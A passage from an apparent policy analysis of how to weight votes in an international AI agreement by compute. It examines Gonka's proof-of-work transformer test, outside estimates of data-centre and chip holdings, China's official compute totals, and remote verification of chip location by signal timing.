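2. Each host uses the seed to build the same transformer, with about 5.5 billion random parameters. The seed also produces a target, which is a list of numbers, or vector, of length 1.
3. The host picks a nonce, mixes it with the seed and its own public key, and turns the mixture into an input of 128 tokens. It then runs the transformer on this input.
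4. It takes the last vector of the output, scales it to length 1 and shuffles its entries into an order that depends on the nonce.
5. If the result lies close enough to the target, the host records the nonce as a hit.

In symbols, a nonce is a hit when

‖P(V_O) − V_T‖ ≤ τ

where V_O is the output vector, P the shuffle, V_T the target and τ the greatest distance allowed. The designers choose τ so that about one nonce in 900 is a hit.

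The details block particular kinds of cheating. Each sprint uses a new seed, so a host cannot do the work beforehand. Because a host's public key is part of its input, it can't copy another host's hits. The shuffle is needed because neural networks, unlike hash functions, are smooth. Similar inputs often give similar outputs, so an attacker could use calculus to move step by step towards the target. When each nonce has its own shuffle, progress on one doesn't help with the next.

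Other hosts check the result. They build the same transformer and rerun it on every nonce the host submitted. Two honest GPUs sometimes round numbers differently, so the checkers allow for a few mismatches. If k of n submitted nonces fail, they calculate the chance that an honest host would have had at least that many failures:

p-value = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p_m)

Here p_m is the rate at which honest machines disagree, which the paper puts at something like one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the p-value falls below a set level, the host gets nothing. Otherwise it keeps its n − k valid hits, and its vote is its share of all valid hits:

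W_i = hits_i / (hits_1 + hits_2 + … + hits_n)

Suppose a host tries 900,000 nonces during a sprint. It should find 1,000 hits, give or take 32. If all hosts together have 20,000 hits, it gets about 5% of the vote. A checker needs to run the transformer only 1,000 times to confirm work that took 900,000 runs. This advantage shrinks as more hosts check the same work. If 900 hosts each checked every submission, checking would use as much compute as the test itself.

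Making up hits is a poor strategy because a randomly chosen nonce fails 899 times in 900. For a list of 1,000, with p_m at one in 100,000, an honest host has about a 1% chance of at least one mismatch and about a one in 20,000 chance of two or more. At a 5% rejection level, an honest host would lose its entire vote for that sprint over a single rounding error. The paper's list of parameters leaves this level blank.

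A typical error of 32 hits in 1,000 is about 3%, which could decide a close vote. If two hosts have 51% and 49% of the compute and find 2,000 hits between them, the smaller host will get more hits in nearly one sprint in five. A host that tries only 9,000 nonces expects ten hits, with a typical error of about a third.

### How secure the test is

The designers know of no successful way to cheat, though they acknowledge that better attacks may appear. They argue that a large random transformer behaves so unpredictably that nobody can find hits faster than by running it. They base this on mathematical results about random neural networks, some of which concern networks of infinite width. The paper reports no attempt to break the test. Bitcoin's hash function also lacks a proof that shortcuts are impossible, but it has withstood many years of attack with a lot of money at stake.

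The paper does not discuss one possible shortcut. A host could run a lower-precision version of the transformer on every nonce, then run the full version only on the promising ones. If the rough version were twice as fast and missed few hits, the host would get nearly twice the weight for the same chips. This might not work, because the unpredictability that the designers describe could also magnify the rounding errors. The designers might not object to the shortcut, since they want hosts to optimise their software, but a scheme meant to count chips would then partly measure programming skill.

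The specification is also inconsistent. Gadaev and colleagues variously derive the target from the shared seed, the host's own seed, or both, and they give the length of the output vectors as both 1,024 and 512. These are probably slips in the write-up, but they mean that nobody could independently reproduce the test from the paper alone.

### Random tests, deposits and challenges

By 2026 the live network had changed this test. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, carried a report that an upgrade had moved the network completely to a second version. According to Gonka's *Glossary*, a host's vote now depends on how many nonces it has processed, and the seed scrambles the hidden layers of a model.

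Counting all processed nonces removes the luck, so a host that processes 900,000 gets credit for 900,000. But under the old rule, each rare hit was evidence of about 900 attempts that nobody had to check. Under the new rule, checkers must either repeat the whole test or rely on a sample.

The tolerance for mismatches also appears to be much looser. In September 2026, Gonka's *Announcements* listed a mismatch rate of 10% and a rejection level of 5% for one newly added model. If the check still has the form of the 2025 test, a host could have about 115 mismatches in 1,000 outputs and pass. A host whose machines rarely disagree with the checkers' could then include some invented outputs without failing.

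The regular test runs about once a day, so a host could borrow chips just for the test. Gonka therefore runs confirmation tests at random times in between. A host loses that day's reward if its confirmed capacity is 50% or less of what it showed in the daily test. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* adds that a host that fails a confirmation test and drops out of the epoch has no vote.

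Random tests make borrowing much more expensive. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, B would pay $450,000 a day to rent 150,000 of them for a one-hour daily test and gain its 12 extra percentage points. If the next test could come at any hour, B would have to rent them all day, for $10.8 million. With only the 50% cut-off, B could still borrow many chips for the daily test alone, since a host could show 300,000 chips in that test and keep its reward with only 151,000 at the random ones.

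An upgrade in October 2026 closed most of this gap for votes. Until then, according to Gonka, a host that suddenly claimed more compute immediately gained more power, including over the checking of other hosts. Now a host's voting power cannot exceed its confirmed compute from the previous epoch. New and returning hosts start with no voting power, although they earn coins for their compute right away.

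The same upgrade introduced challenges, in which an approved challenger can make a host stop its paid work and run the test at full capacity until the next regular test. The challenger puts up a payment, which the host receives if it passes. If the host fails, the challenger gets the money back and the host suffers the usual penalty for a failed confirmation. Gonka added challenges because its statistics on everyday work might not reveal every gap between claimed and available capacity. However, it follows from Douceur's result that a host tested alone could pass by borrowing machines from another host for the day.

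A host must deposit coins to activate its full weight, and the required deposit grows with its test results. In an example from Gonka's *Designing a Compute-Native Decentralized Economy* (2025), an H100 that produces about 1,600 valid nonces per epoch needs a deposit of 100 coins, or 0.0625 coins per nonce. By default, a host loses 20% of its deposit for cheating and 10% for missing too much work.

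Unlike a test alone, a deposit gives hosts something to lose, but it also favours hosts that joined early. In June 2026, Gonka said that no exchange had listed its coin and that people mainly obtained it by running hosts. A host could therefore have much more voting weight than another with identical chips because it had been collecting coins for longer.

### Hosts vote on how to measure compute

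Gonka originally tested every host on the same model. It now runs separate tests on several models, and a nonce takes much more work on some of them than on others. The network calculates weight by multiplying each host's result on a model by that model's coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.246, for example, 1,000 units of test output become a weight of 246.

The hosts set these coefficients by compute-weighted vote, so they decide how their own voting weight is measured. In August 2026 they passed a proposal to raise the coefficient for one DeepSeek model from 0.214 to 0.246, an increase of 15%. In September they added a GLM model with a coefficient of 0.62 and removed two other models. Since October the coefficients have adjusted automatically, but only within ranges that the hosts also set by vote.

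This gives a majority a way to entrench itself. Suppose that hosts whose chips run one model especially well hold 70% of the votes, and they raise its coefficient by half. Their share rises to 78% without anyone buying a chip. The other hosts can't stop them, because a veto takes 33.4% of the votes. Switching to the favoured model would help those hosts only if their own chips ran it well.

Nothing in Gonka's voting record shows that hosts have done this. Gonka presents the DeepSeek increase as the correction of a measurement error, and the September proposal passed with 309,308 votes in favour, 3,168 abstentions and none against. The figures behind that proposal came from one team, and a second participant validated them. Hosts still have the power to do it, though, and a state with a large share of the votes in a treaty would have much more reason to use that power.

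The choice of test changes what each type of chip is worth. In August 2026 Gonka compared the best weight that servers with eight chips could get, at the coefficients then on offer:

| Server | Model it runs | Weight compared with the H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | MiniMax M2.7 | 1.00 |
| 8 × H200 | MiniMax M2.7 | 1.46 |
| 8 × B200 | Kimi K2.6 | 2.96 |
| 8 × B300 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.37 |

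An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more and faster memory. Their total processing performance is the same, but Gonka gives the H200 46% more weight. For running large models, Gonka's test is probably a better guide than processing performance, because memory matters there. But results also vary by model. In measurements that Gonka cites, one B200 matched about 3.2 H100s when both ran a Qwen model and about 6.4 when they ran Kimi. No single conversion rate could be right for both, so anyone designing such a scheme has to choose which kind of AI work to count.

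Gonka now uses the coefficients to steer hosts as well as to measure them. It aims for each of its three models to have about a third of the network's compute, and it scores any compute above that share at the model's lowest coefficient. In October, hosts approved a range of 0.2214 to 1.2403 for the DeepSeek model's coefficient, so the same test result could count more than five times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. The coefficient normally changes by at most 5% per epoch, and at that rate it would take about a month to rise from 0.246 to the maximum.

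Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC* also describes penalties. A host that does not run an approved model can delegate its say in checking that model to another host or formally refuse. It loses about 10% of its weight if it refuses, and can lose about 15% if it does nothing. These rules suit a business that wants to offer several models, but they make a host's weight reflect how useful its compute is to Gonka rather than how much compute it has. A treaty that borrowed the test would need to leave out the incentives, and would be wise to let someone other than the weighted voters set the coefficients.

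### Three hosts with a quarter of the votes

Some of the voting power on Gonka doesn't depend on compute. The project team runs three "genesis guardians", and the network raises their combined power to 0.33334 times that of all other hosts, or about 25% of the total, however many chips they have. Gonka describes this as temporary protection against an attacker who might buy a majority cheaply while the network is small.

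According to Gonka, the guardians can neither pass nor veto a proposal on their own. Gonka's *Proposals* gives the default quorum as 33.4% of all voting power, but by September 2026 the network's announcements gave it as 25%. However, the three guardians together hold almost exactly 25%, so a proposal they all supported would need hardly any other votes if nobody objected.

Low turnout makes this a practical concern. One proposal in September received 25,291 votes in favour and none against, but failed because turnout was only about 6%. Two days later the hosts approved a new version with 123,754 votes, roughly 29% of total voting power if that total had stayed the same. An attacker therefore needs to outweigh only the hosts who vote, who may be a small fraction of the network.

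The guardians' extra power ends automatically when the network's total power reaches 15 million. Based on the turnout figures, the total was about 420,000 in September 2026, so it would have to grow about 35-fold first. Hosts can also vote to change the threshold.

### Renting the votes

Proof of work shows that an actor could use the chips during the test, whether it owned or rented them. Attackers have exploited this on smaller blockchains. Around the start of August 2020, one attacker rented enough hashing power to rewrite thousands of blocks of Ethereum Classic, which used proof of work much as Bitcoin does. The analysis company Bitquery estimated that the attacker spent about $192,000 on the rental and took about $5.6 million by spending the same coins twice.

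Gonka is small enough for this to be a concern. In April 2026 it claimed only about 4,000 GPUs, or about 0.02% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. Suppose all 4,000 are H100s backed by full deposits, and an attacker rents another 4,000. Under the October rules, the attacker needs them for two days, one to have its compute confirmed and one to vote. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $576,000, less the value of any coins the attacker earns over those two days.

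The deposit is a much bigger obstacle for the attacker than the test is. Without a deposit, only a fifth of the attacker's weight is active, which gives it 800 units against the ordinary hosts' 4,000. Since the guardians hold a quarter of the votes, the attacker gets 12.5%. With a full deposit, it has as much weight as all the ordinary hosts combined and gets 37.5% of the votes, which is enough to veto anything. At the 2025 paper's example rate, the full deposit would be 400,000 coins, more than the entire network originally issued in a day.

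Renting extra chips would be harder in a scheme that covered most of the world's compute. There are about 5,000 times as many chips outside Gonka's network as inside it for an attacker to choose from. If nearly all large owners took the same test at the same time, an actor could rent extra chips only from someone who would lose the votes for those chips. Some owners might still sell their votes this way, and the ledger would not show it.

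### What the ledger leaves out

Gonka acknowledges that "the chain does not verify real hardware." A host can describe its equipment however it likes, and several servers can appear as a single machine. The network counts only their combined output. For a vote, this is mostly an advantage, since it doesn't matter whether the work came from 100 fast chips or 300 slow ones.

But output doesn't show where the chips are or who owns them. If a company rents 10,000 GPUs in another country and passes the test with them, the ledger credits the key that submitted the results. It doesn't show which government could seize the machines, or whether their owner could switch them off the next morning. It also doesn't distinguish a group of independent hosts from a single owner with many keys. That does no harm under a simple majority of weights, but it would matter under any rule that also counted members,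 such as a requirement that two thirds of them agree.

A ledger also does not record compute that an actor keeps out of the test. If an actor has 200,000 chips but tests only 50,000, the ledger shows 50,000. That is good enough for a vote, but not for a cap or for a quorum based on a share of the world's compute.

Taking part also costs money, because chips running a test can't do anything else. An hour-long test each day would use about 4% of an actor's computing time, not counting any random confirmations. For A, with its 500,000 H100s, that time would be worth $1.5 million a day at the rent assumed above. Most of the world's AI compute sits in private data centres whose owners have shown no interest in an arrangement like this. They would have no votes under a strict rule of counting only proven compute.

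## The case for estimating private data-centre capacity from outside

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies publish no proof of how much they own, but outsiders can gather evidence without their permission from permits, satellite images of cooling equipment, and chip makers' reports to investors.

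Estimating capacity from outside also covers actors that refuse to take part, and a quorum based on the world's compute has to include them. Because each actor's weight is its share of the total, overestimating everyone's compute by 20% would not change the weights, so only errors that affect some actors more than others matter.

### From a site's power to its chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers estimate the number of chips in a data centre, starting from a satellite image.

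1. They find the site through news reports, permits or satellite images. From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, apart from its cooling units, backup generators and substation.
2. They identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They work out the IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can use. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits it.
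4. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment.
5. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each one.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers. If the researchers don't know which chips a site has, they assume it has whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier.

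One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch's model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Permits for backup generators offer another check, since owners often install enough to run the whole site. However, the largest AI data centres increasingly have less.

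Estimates are not always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch could compare the model's estimates with another figure, they came to between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch's researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data. They think an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

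The main source of error, though, is uncertainty about what the building contains. Cooling equipment shows how many chips a site could run, but not which chips the owner has installed or whether the racks are full.

### What 100 megawatts can hold

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a 100-megawatt site would hold about 67,000 of the same chips.

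This is probably too many. Colossus used H100s and H200s, and Epoch estimates that each needs 1,472 watts of IT power. On that estimate, 1.5 kilowatts per chip leaves only 28 watts for cooling and other losses. Epoch normally assumes that a site's total power at peak is 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. At 1.4, a site that draws 100 megawatts has about 71 megawatts for its computers, enough for 48,500 H100s.

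Newer chips use more power but do much more computation. Nvidia's B200, one generation after the H100, needs about 2,080 watts of IT power and counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

| What the 100 MW site is like | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratio as Colossus | 66,700 | 66,700 |
| H100s, after allowing 1.4 for cooling and losses | 48,500 | 48,500 |
| B200s, with the same allowance | 34,300 | 86,000 |
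| B200s, but the hall is half full | 17,200 | 43,000 |

The H100-equivalents differ by a factor of two, even though the site's power is the same in every row.

Compute per megawatt also depends on whose chips a site uses. Epoch AI's figures give about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Stargate Abilene in Texas, which has recent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives about 840 for a site with Google's own chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives about 480 for a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's. At those rates, 100 megawatts of IT power could support between 48,000 and 124,000 H100-equivalents.

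It is harder to see whether a hall is full. At Horinger, Epoch's researchers took the coloured blur that moving fans leave on satellite images, and cars parked outside, as signs that buildings were running. These signs don't show how many racks are in use, so the researchers applied the surrounding district's reported occupancy rate, about 76%, to each building. Even the site's power meter might not show whether a hall is full. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a 70% reading could come from a full hall with ordinary idle time or from a partly empty one running at full load.

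### From chip sales to owners

Outsiders can instead start with the chip makers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates focuses on Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute.

1. Epoch divides Nvidia's AI chip revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold.
2. It finds out how much of that revenue came from the biggest customers. Nvidia regularly puts their share at about half.
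3. It divides this part among the companies, using analysts' estimates. For 2024 these give Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.
4. It checks the shares against each company's capital spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch raised its share to about 13%.
5. It corrects for discounts, because big customers get more chips for their money.

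If big customers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, the correction is

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

Buyers with half the market and a 10% discount get about 6% more chips than one would estimate from their spending. Epoch then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. To show the uncertainty, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the range of the middle 90% of results.

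This method assigns each chip to only one owner, so two actors can't both get credit for it. Its errors are also the most likely to cancel out. If Epoch overestimates the total number of Nvidia chips, it overestimates every Nvidia customer's stock of them in proportion. The errors don't cancel completely, because Google would lose some weight relative to companies that get all their chips from Nvidia.

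The largest error comes from dividing the sales among buyers. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips of the H100 generation in 2024. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it did. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to smaller cloud companies and other owners for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. Epoch has also published different figures for the share held by the five largest owners, putting it at about two thirds as well as the 71%.

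Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. The chips may not run for weeks or months, and until then they are not available compute. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also credit chips to their owner rather than to whoever uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a scheme that used these estimates would give Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon votes for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic were using. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents separate estimates of use for five leading developers. A scheme would have to choose one set or the other, because adding them would count many chips twice.

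### From company filings to chips

Some companies disclose enough for outsiders to work out their stock directly. CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is an increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, which is the source of Epoch's figure for the H100. An independent calculation from server specifications gives 1,454 watts.

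In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity each quarter but not its number of GPUs. Its capacity reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated a fleet of about 497,000 GPUs. That is equivalent to 781,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

Epoch then checked the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rents, and with customers using 80% of the capacity, those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The close match is reassuring, but it depends on the assumed 80% usage. At 70%, the expected revenue would be $4.3 billion.

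The main source of error in estimating compute from company disclosures is that companies choose what to disclose and how to define it. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had training compute equal to 120,000 H100s, but not how it had converted its chips. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and the company doesn't say how much goes on AI. CoreWeave's disclosures are unusually informative because it does little besides renting out AI chips. A listed company risks prosecution if it lies in a filing, but it may not have to report its chips at all.

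### How much of the world the estimates cover

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. A few days earlier, Epoch AI had listed it at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. If votes were weighted by these estimates, the owner's weight would have changed noticeably between two votes in the same week, whether more of the site had come into use or Epoch AI had revised its estimate.

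Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval is wide enough to matter for votes. A company with a tenth of the database's compute, and no sites outside it, could have anywhere from 3% to 7.9% of the world total. Sales data cover much more compute but don't show where the chips are. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that Epoch had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in chips sold by five makers.

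Pilz and colleagues took a broader but thinner sample. They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and records of AI models, and compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included only systems with at least 1% of the speed of the fastest one at the time. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China 15%.

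"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and according to the paper, adding a single system could change the overall distribution significantly. The paper still treats the national shares as fairly reliable because they were checked against other data. Changes over time are less certain. China's share appeared to reach about 40% in early 2022, but it is unclear whether that really happened.

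Their results also show how much the choice of unit can matter. In 16-bit operations, the American systems in the dataset had 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20. If only these two countries voted, China would have 17% of the weight. Pilz and colleagues also convert the totals into H100-equivalents, using the shortest number format that each chip supports. That gives 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, and China's weight falls to 11%, presumably because fewer of the Chinese chips get faster on shorter numbers. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds for its H100-equivalents where it can, so China would have a reason to object to them as the basis for votes.

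### China's official totals

China publishes national totals for AI compute, which it calls intelligent computing. The United States has no equivalent. According to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), this is because private companies own most American capacity and measure it in different ways. A scheme based on official figures would therefore have no total for the United States, one of the two largest actors.

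China's figures are in EFLOPS, each equal to 10^18 operations a second. The last column below shows how many H100s would have the same speed in the 16-bit format.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Same speed in H100s, if the total is 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
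| July 2026 | about 2,450 | 2.5 million |

The first of these totals comes from Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, and the second from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The third comes from CGTN (2026), which specifies that it is 16-bit. The June 2026 total comes from the Digital China Summit (2026) and the July one from *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. Part of the 12% increase in July may reflect a change of source rather than new chips, because the June figure comes from the industry ministry and the July one from the National Data Administration.

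The 16-bit label matters because older figures are much smaller. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Associated Press of Pakistan's *China's computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually* gives 725.3 EFLOPS for the same year, eight times as much. Both figures could describe the same chips, because AI chips are several times faster at 16 bits than at 32. The academy's figure comes from a count towards China's national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, which Hanso (2025) gives in the 32-bit format in *More than Meets the AI*. If a treaty asked each state for its EFLOPS without specifying the format, China could truthfully report the larger figure and multiply its weight by eight without adding any chips.

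Official totals and outside estimates also count different things. China's total covers compute inside the country, whoever owns it, while Epoch's ownership figures cover chips that Chinese companies have bought, including those kept abroad. A national count can also leave out a lot. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, omits Hong Kong and Macau and counts general-purpose computing in servers only.

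Outsiders can roughly check the official totals. Epoch estimates that Chinese customers have legally bought Nvidia chips equal to about 400,000 H100s since 2022. Smuggled chips could add between 300,000 and 1.6 million, for a total of 0.7 million to 2 million before counting Huawei's chips. The official 1.6 million for December 2025 is therefore plausible, but a total half as large would have been about as plausible, so the comparison gives little protection against exaggeration.

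Pilz and colleagues' dataset contained 190 EFLOPS of 16-bit capacity in China in March 2025, or 24% of the official total three months later. If both figures are right and count the same kinds of machine, the dataset covers more of China's compute than the 10–20% it covers worldwide. Assuming it covers 15% of the compute everywhere else, China's true share of the world total would be about 10%, rather than the 15% in the dataset.

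Single sites are easier to check. The Digital China Summit reported that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Epoch estimates that Horinger, presumably one of them, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If China published the locations of all 52, outsiders could estimate the capacity of the others too.

### Whether the estimates could set weights

In the three-actor example, B declared 300,000 H100-equivalents but had only 150,000. If outsiders could estimate each actor's compute to within a factor of 1.4, their estimate for B would fall between 107,000 and 210,000. Even the top of that range is far below what B declared, so outside estimates would reveal the overstatement without B's consent.

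Outside estimates are much less useful for deciding who has a majority. A's true weight is 58.8%. If outsiders underestimate A by a factor of 1.4 and overestimate B and C by the same factor, A's weight comes out at 42%. If they make the opposite errors, it comes out at 74%.

Estimates of an actor's total capacity should improve when it has many sites, because some errors cancel. If a typical error for one site is about 26%, which is roughly what Epoch's factor of 1.4 implies, the error for the total of ten equal sites would be about 8%, provided the errors are independent. But if outsiders are wrong about which chips a company buys, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction at all of its sites.

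The three methods can also be checked against one another. Epoch's sales figures imply that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and its site estimate puts about 250,000 at Abilene by September. Oracle could plausibly have put about half of its purchases in its largest site. The methods are not entirely separate, because Epoch bases its estimate of xAI's chips on xAI's data centres, and its estimate of Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's data centres. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch tries to use only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates what a site contains.

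Researchers who study treaties are cautious about such evidence. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than their six main layers of verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence could detect large data centres, but it also lists ways to evade each method, such as building underground, pumping heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

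An actor that wants votes would try to look bigger instead. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. To appear to have another 150,000 H100s, B would need about 220 megawatts of empty halls with working fans. These would cost about $2.6 billion, compared with $8.4 billion with computers installed. Analysts who relied on satellite images might credit B with the extra chips, but those who tracked sales would find no matching purchases. Electricity records would also help. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have used energy consumption to look for exaggeration in China's reported economic growth.

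Nobody gets votes from today's estimates, so companies have little to gain from misleading Epoch in particular, and Epoch can treat their statements about their chips as fairly good evidence. If votes depended on the estimates, companies would have a reason to influence every source they could, from press releases to the analysts' reports that Epoch uses to divide up Nvidia's sales.

### A ledger and a private data centre compared

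In the table below, the ledger column describes Gonka, and the other column describes Epoch's site and ownership estimates.

| | Compute on a public ledger | Private compute estimated from outside |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Work that chips finished during a test | Chips that a site could run, or that a company has probably bought |
| Who can check it | Anyone can read the results, and other hosts recheck the work | Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but some satellite images and analysts' reports cost money |
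| How fresh it is | About a day old | Days to months old for sites, months old for sales |
| Does it show ownership? | No, only the key that submitted the work | Yes for the largest companies, but not for about a quarter of Nvidia's compute |
| Does it show location? | No | Yes for listed sites, no for sales |
| Does it show idle reserves? | No, untested chips don't appear | It includes them but can't separate them from busy chips |
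| What it reveals about the owner | Tested capacity, deposits and votes, under a key | Sites, power supply, suppliers and approximate capacity, without the owner's consent |
| Share of world compute covered | About 0.02% of frontier AI chips | About 46% by site (30–79%), and most legal sales |

Interpreting outside evidence also takes skill that few people have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies. States in a voting scheme would probably want their own analysts, who might disagree.

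A scheme can't simply add the two columns together to cover more of the world. If a Gonka host rents GPUs from CoreWeave, both columns count those GPUs, and without locations on the ledger nobody could pick out the duplicates.

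## Whether the location of chips can be verified

If votes belong to states, a chip's location can decide whose vote it adds to. If an American company runs 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, a scheme that counts chips by location would credit them to Malaysia, while one that counts them by ownership would credit them to the United States. If votes belong to companies, the owner gets the credit wherever the chips are, but inspectors still need an address to visit and the local government's permission to enter. Checking locations can also expose double counting. If a cloud company and its customer each claim 10,000 chips, and both sets turn out to be in one hall with room for only 10,000, they are claiming the same chips.

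An inspector in the building can see where the chips are. Most of the recent debate is about whether anyone can verify their location remotely.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that owners could fake them. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

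1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records the time the exchange took.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Nothing travels faster than light, and the message has to go both ways, so

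greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

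A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a reply may be slow because the chip is far away, the network is congested, or the message took an indirect route. Congestion and indirect routes can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can ask many times and keep the fastest reply.

The time the chip takes to sign also makes the distance estimate less precise. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the verifier can't confirm that even a chip in the next room is less than 600 km away. The verifier could subtract the 4 milliseconds, but only if it is sure that nobody can produce the same signature faster.

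### Outside China or inside Malaysia

Researchers developed these checks mainly for export controls, where officials want to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. That may be precise enough for export officials, but anyone allocating votes to states by their compute would need to know which country the chip is in.

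Distinguishing a chip in Malaysia from one in Singapore requires very fast replies, because many of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, just across a narrow strait from Singapore. To place a chip within 50 km of a server, the round trip must take no more than a third of a millisecond, and a circle of that size around a server in Johor could still include part of Singapore. Using several servers can narrow the area. A chip within 750 km of each of two servers 1,200 km apart must be in the lens-shaped area where the two circles overlap.

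Showing that a chip is inside a country also raises a problem of trust. A single server can show this only if the whole circle in which the chip could be lies within the country, so the server has to be there too. The government that gains votes from the chip would then control the land, power supply and cables around the server used to verify it. Rival states would probably want to guard the server themselves or put it in a sealed enclosure. Officials enforcing export controls avoid this problem because they can put their servers in friendly countries.

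In one respect, the method is better suited to allocating votes than to enforcing export controls. A smuggler gains nothing by answering, and officials who get no answer can't tell whether the chip is in China, broken or switched off. An owner who wants votes has a reason to answer quickly, even if that means paying for a better connection to the server. The method would leave out some sites, including military data centres with no internet connection, and their owners would have to admit inspectors or go without the votes.

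### The secret key

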